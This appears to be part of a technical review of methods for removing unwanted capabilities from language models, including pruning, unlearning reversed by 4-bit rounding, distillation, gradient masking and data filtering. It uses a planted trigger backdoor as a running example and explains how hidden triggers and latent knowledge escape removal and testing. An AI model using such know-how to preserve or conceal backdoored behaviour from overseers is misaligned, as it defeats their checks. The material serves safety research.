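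A score based on slopes can miss backup copies. Suppose two copies each contribute 1 to a sum that a later step caps at 1. A small change to either copy has no effect, so both score zero. Deleting one copy is harmless, but deleting both destroys the behaviour. The score also misses a backup that is inactive until the main mechanism fails, like the compensating attention layers that McGrath and colleagues observed. Orgad and colleagues calculated the scores on the intact model, where such a backup would not yet have taken over. Scoring the weights again after each round of pruning could reveal it. Such backups may explain part of the ability that survived the strongest attack, but so may the weights that the method exempted because ordinary tasks need them.

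The method also needs examples in which the behaviour occurs. In the French case, a developer who has French answers but not the eight-character string could find weights that help the model write French. The weights that detect the string would score zero because they would have no effect on those examples.

Brief fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the pruned ability. The training was too short to teach the models the relevant subjects, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. But recovery was incomplete, and some answers looked like harmful advice but contained nothing usable. The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful almost as well as before pruning.

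Orgad and colleagues also pruned models before an unwanted behaviour had developed. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a model in this way to find the weights involved, deleted those weights from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning. The pruned model still learned to give the bad advice in that area, but it behaved badly elsewhere less often.

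### Unlearning that rounding reverses

Unlearning usually makes small changes to many weights instead of deleting a few. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, 2024) tested unlearning methods on models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The methods trained each model to make that text less likely while preserving performance on other material. The models then retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83 percent.

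The table shows how closely the models reproduced passages from the novels, where 100 is a perfect match. The unlearned model comes from one typical method.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Never fine-tuned on the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning uses very low learning rates to protect other abilities, so most weights hardly move and round to the same 4-bit values as before. For example, if the largest weight is 0.2, 4-bit values are 0.025 apart and 8-bit values are about 0.0016 apart. Changing the weights by 0.0005 then changes the 4-bit values of about 2 percent of them and the 8-bit values of about a third.

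The side effects of unlearning support this explanation. Unlearning had lowered the same model's score to 33.7 on related material it was meant to retain. After 4-bit rounding, the score rose to 51.3, almost the same as the rounded original model's 50.5. Rounding apparently undid the whole update, including this unintended loss.

Most planted backdoors survived 4-bit rounding in the earlier experiments, although they also came from modest changes to the weights. This is probably because backdoor training can leave a wide margin, whereas unlearning suppresses an otherwise intact capability with as small a change as possible, so losing part of that change lets the capability return.

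Zhang and colleagues applied a higher learning rate only to the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. With the method in the table, the 4-bit score for reproducing the novels fell from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on related material also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another unlearning method, the higher rate reduced the score on general factual questions to zero.

Later methods also try to make the changes survive rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger changes in selected layers and measures the share of weights that move by at least half a rounding step. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses a low-rank adapter to make its changes. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that still suppress the unwanted text when they are changed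 slightly.

After unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a model rounded to 4 bits scored 0.9 for reproducing the novels, while a model that had never been fine-tuned on them scored 14.0. A model that merely didn't know the text should score about 14, so the lower score may mean that the model had learned to avoid the text while still storing some of it. A low score after rounding therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

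### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

A model can retain a capability even after training makes its outputs nearly identical to those of a model that never had it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two matched almost exactly. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same result in an arithmetic experiment, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

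A new network with random weights, however, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model after being trained to imitate it. Training one network to imitate another is called distillation. Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning into new networks. The new networks kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the unlearned models did, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

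The developer doesn't have to know where the original network stored the capability, because none of its weights carry over. But the outputs used for distillation must not display the capability. In the arithmetic experiments, results were worse when the unlearned model could still do some multiplication and division.

Distillation from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. Each weight becomes

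(1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

and distillation then repairs the wanted abilities. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and receives a little noise. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more repair. At the strongest settings, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computing cost.

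Like retraining after pruning, the repair does not restore behaviours that the training text never requires. Extra copies of such a behaviour could average out some of the noise, but they should help little against the shrinking, which weakens all of them equally.

The evidence is less favourable for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by about 5 percent. Other robust unlearning methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since the distillation text was only 0.015 percent the size of the original training corpus.

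### Confining a capability during training

A developer can also decide where a capability goes before the model learns it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of each layer for an unwanted subject. In a model with 64 million weights, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons per layer. The training text fell into three groups:

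- Text labelled as unwanted updated only the reserved weights.
- Some text labelled as wanted ran with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learned to work without them.
- All other text trained the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. This removes every copy of the capability stored in those weights, however many there are.

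Unlabelled text could still teach the unwanted subject to the rest of the network. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues treated Spanish as the unwanted subject in a set of English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights.

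Labelled text appears to establish Spanish in the reserved weights first, so that those weights respond to unlabelled Spanish and receive most of the update. This might not work for a one-in-a-million trigger, because the reserved weights need enough labelled examples to learn the behaviour.

In a larger test, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on biology and counted the tokens it needed to reach the level of an ordinary model:

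| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Removing biology articles from the training data | 85 million |
| Also removing articles from neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking required about 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. Slightly worse general performance may also explain some of the slow relearning, so masking's small advantage over removing only biology articles is uncertain. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, and the models were too small to test directly for dangerous skills.

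Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave each restricted subject its own removable module, so that one training run could serve users with different permissions. In an 800-million-weight model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Removing a module made its subject about as hard to relearn as if the developers had filtered that subject out of the training data. When only part of the data had labels, the modules worked far better than filtering. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with substantially more tokens.

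*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to already trained models by adding removable adapters on top of frozen weights. It covers reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion weights and fine-tuning on one with 32 billion. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors that labelled the unwanted behaviour systematically missed some cases.

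### Filtering the training data

If the unwanted material never enters the training data, the model should have no unwanted capability to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 to 9 percent of all documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

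They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text in 10,000 steps. The models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle for someone who already has the equipment, though collecting good training material could be. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage with the answer. Adding a safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such passages together.

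Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text. The link between an eight-character string and French is precise knowledge, so removing every document that contains the string should keep a model from learning it.

Harmless documents can also contain short pieces of unwanted material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their 1.8-billion-weight model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect of filtering increased with model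 size.

Labelling errors remain a problem for filtering. In the Spanish experiment, missing even a small share of the Spanish text quickly made filtering less effective. Rathi and Radford could compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this also removes useful material. For rare triggers, the filter must miss very few documents. If it caught 99 percent of the 25,600 documents that taught Gaperon its switch to French, 256 would remain. Shilov and colleagues point to earlier work in which the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew.

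### Which methods have to find every copy?

The methods differ most in whether they have to find every copy of a capability in the weights:

| Method | Must it find every copy? | What the developer must identify |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted pruning | Yes, unless the missed copies are too weak to work alone | Examples of the behaviour and the weights behind it |
| Unlearning | It need not locate them, but it must suppress all of them | Examples of the unwanted behaviour |
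| Selective gradient masking | No, if nearly all of them form in the reserved part | Enough of the training text to start the process |
| Data filtering | No, because none should form | Nearly all the relevant training text |
| Distillation into a fresh network | No, because the old weights are discarded | Examples for suppressing the behaviour in the original model's outputs |
| Distillation into a damaged copy | No, but copies may survive mild damage | The same examples |

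Storing a behaviour redundantly therefore protects it mainly against methods that edit a finished network. Filtering and masking require finding examples of the behaviour in the data, not copies of it in the weights, and redundancy in the weights does not make those examples harder to find.

Distillation into a fresh network might remove a behaviour that nobody knows about. If the distillation text never contains the eight-character string, the original model never switches to French during distillation, and the new network has no obvious way to learn the switch. Lee and colleagues did not test hidden triggers, so this is only an inference. Useful rare behaviours that the text does not trigger would disappear in the same way.

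### Checking that a capability is gone

A tester who doesn't use the eight-character string may never see the switch to French, however many prompts they try. The hidden capability is even harder to detect in Lee and colleagues' bilingual model. Even on Korean text, its outputs matched those of a model that didn't know Korean, and only further training exposed the difference.

Refusals can also hide a difference between the pruned and unpruned models. In Orgad and colleagues' study, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model refused almost every direct harmful request both before and after pruning, so those requests could not show whether pruning had worked. Weak attacks can be misleading as well. Under mild versions of one prompting attack, the pruned Llama model's harmfulness rating was at most 0.004, but a stronger version raised it to 0.245, about the same as the unpruned model's 0.218.

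Measuring how quickly a model relearns a capability is more informative than testing its answers, but it requires examples of the capability and, ideally, a comparison model that never had it. For a backdoor, the examples must include the trigger, so someone who doesn't know it can't run the test. Slow relearning of one capability is also not evidence that the model has lost any other.

A model's development records can provide evidence that tests of its answers cannot. If a developer searches the complete training data and doesn't find a suspected trigger, the model is unlikely to have learned a link to it. But the developer has to know what to search for. A filter for dangerous subjects, for example, would probably not have removed Gaperon's doctored documents.
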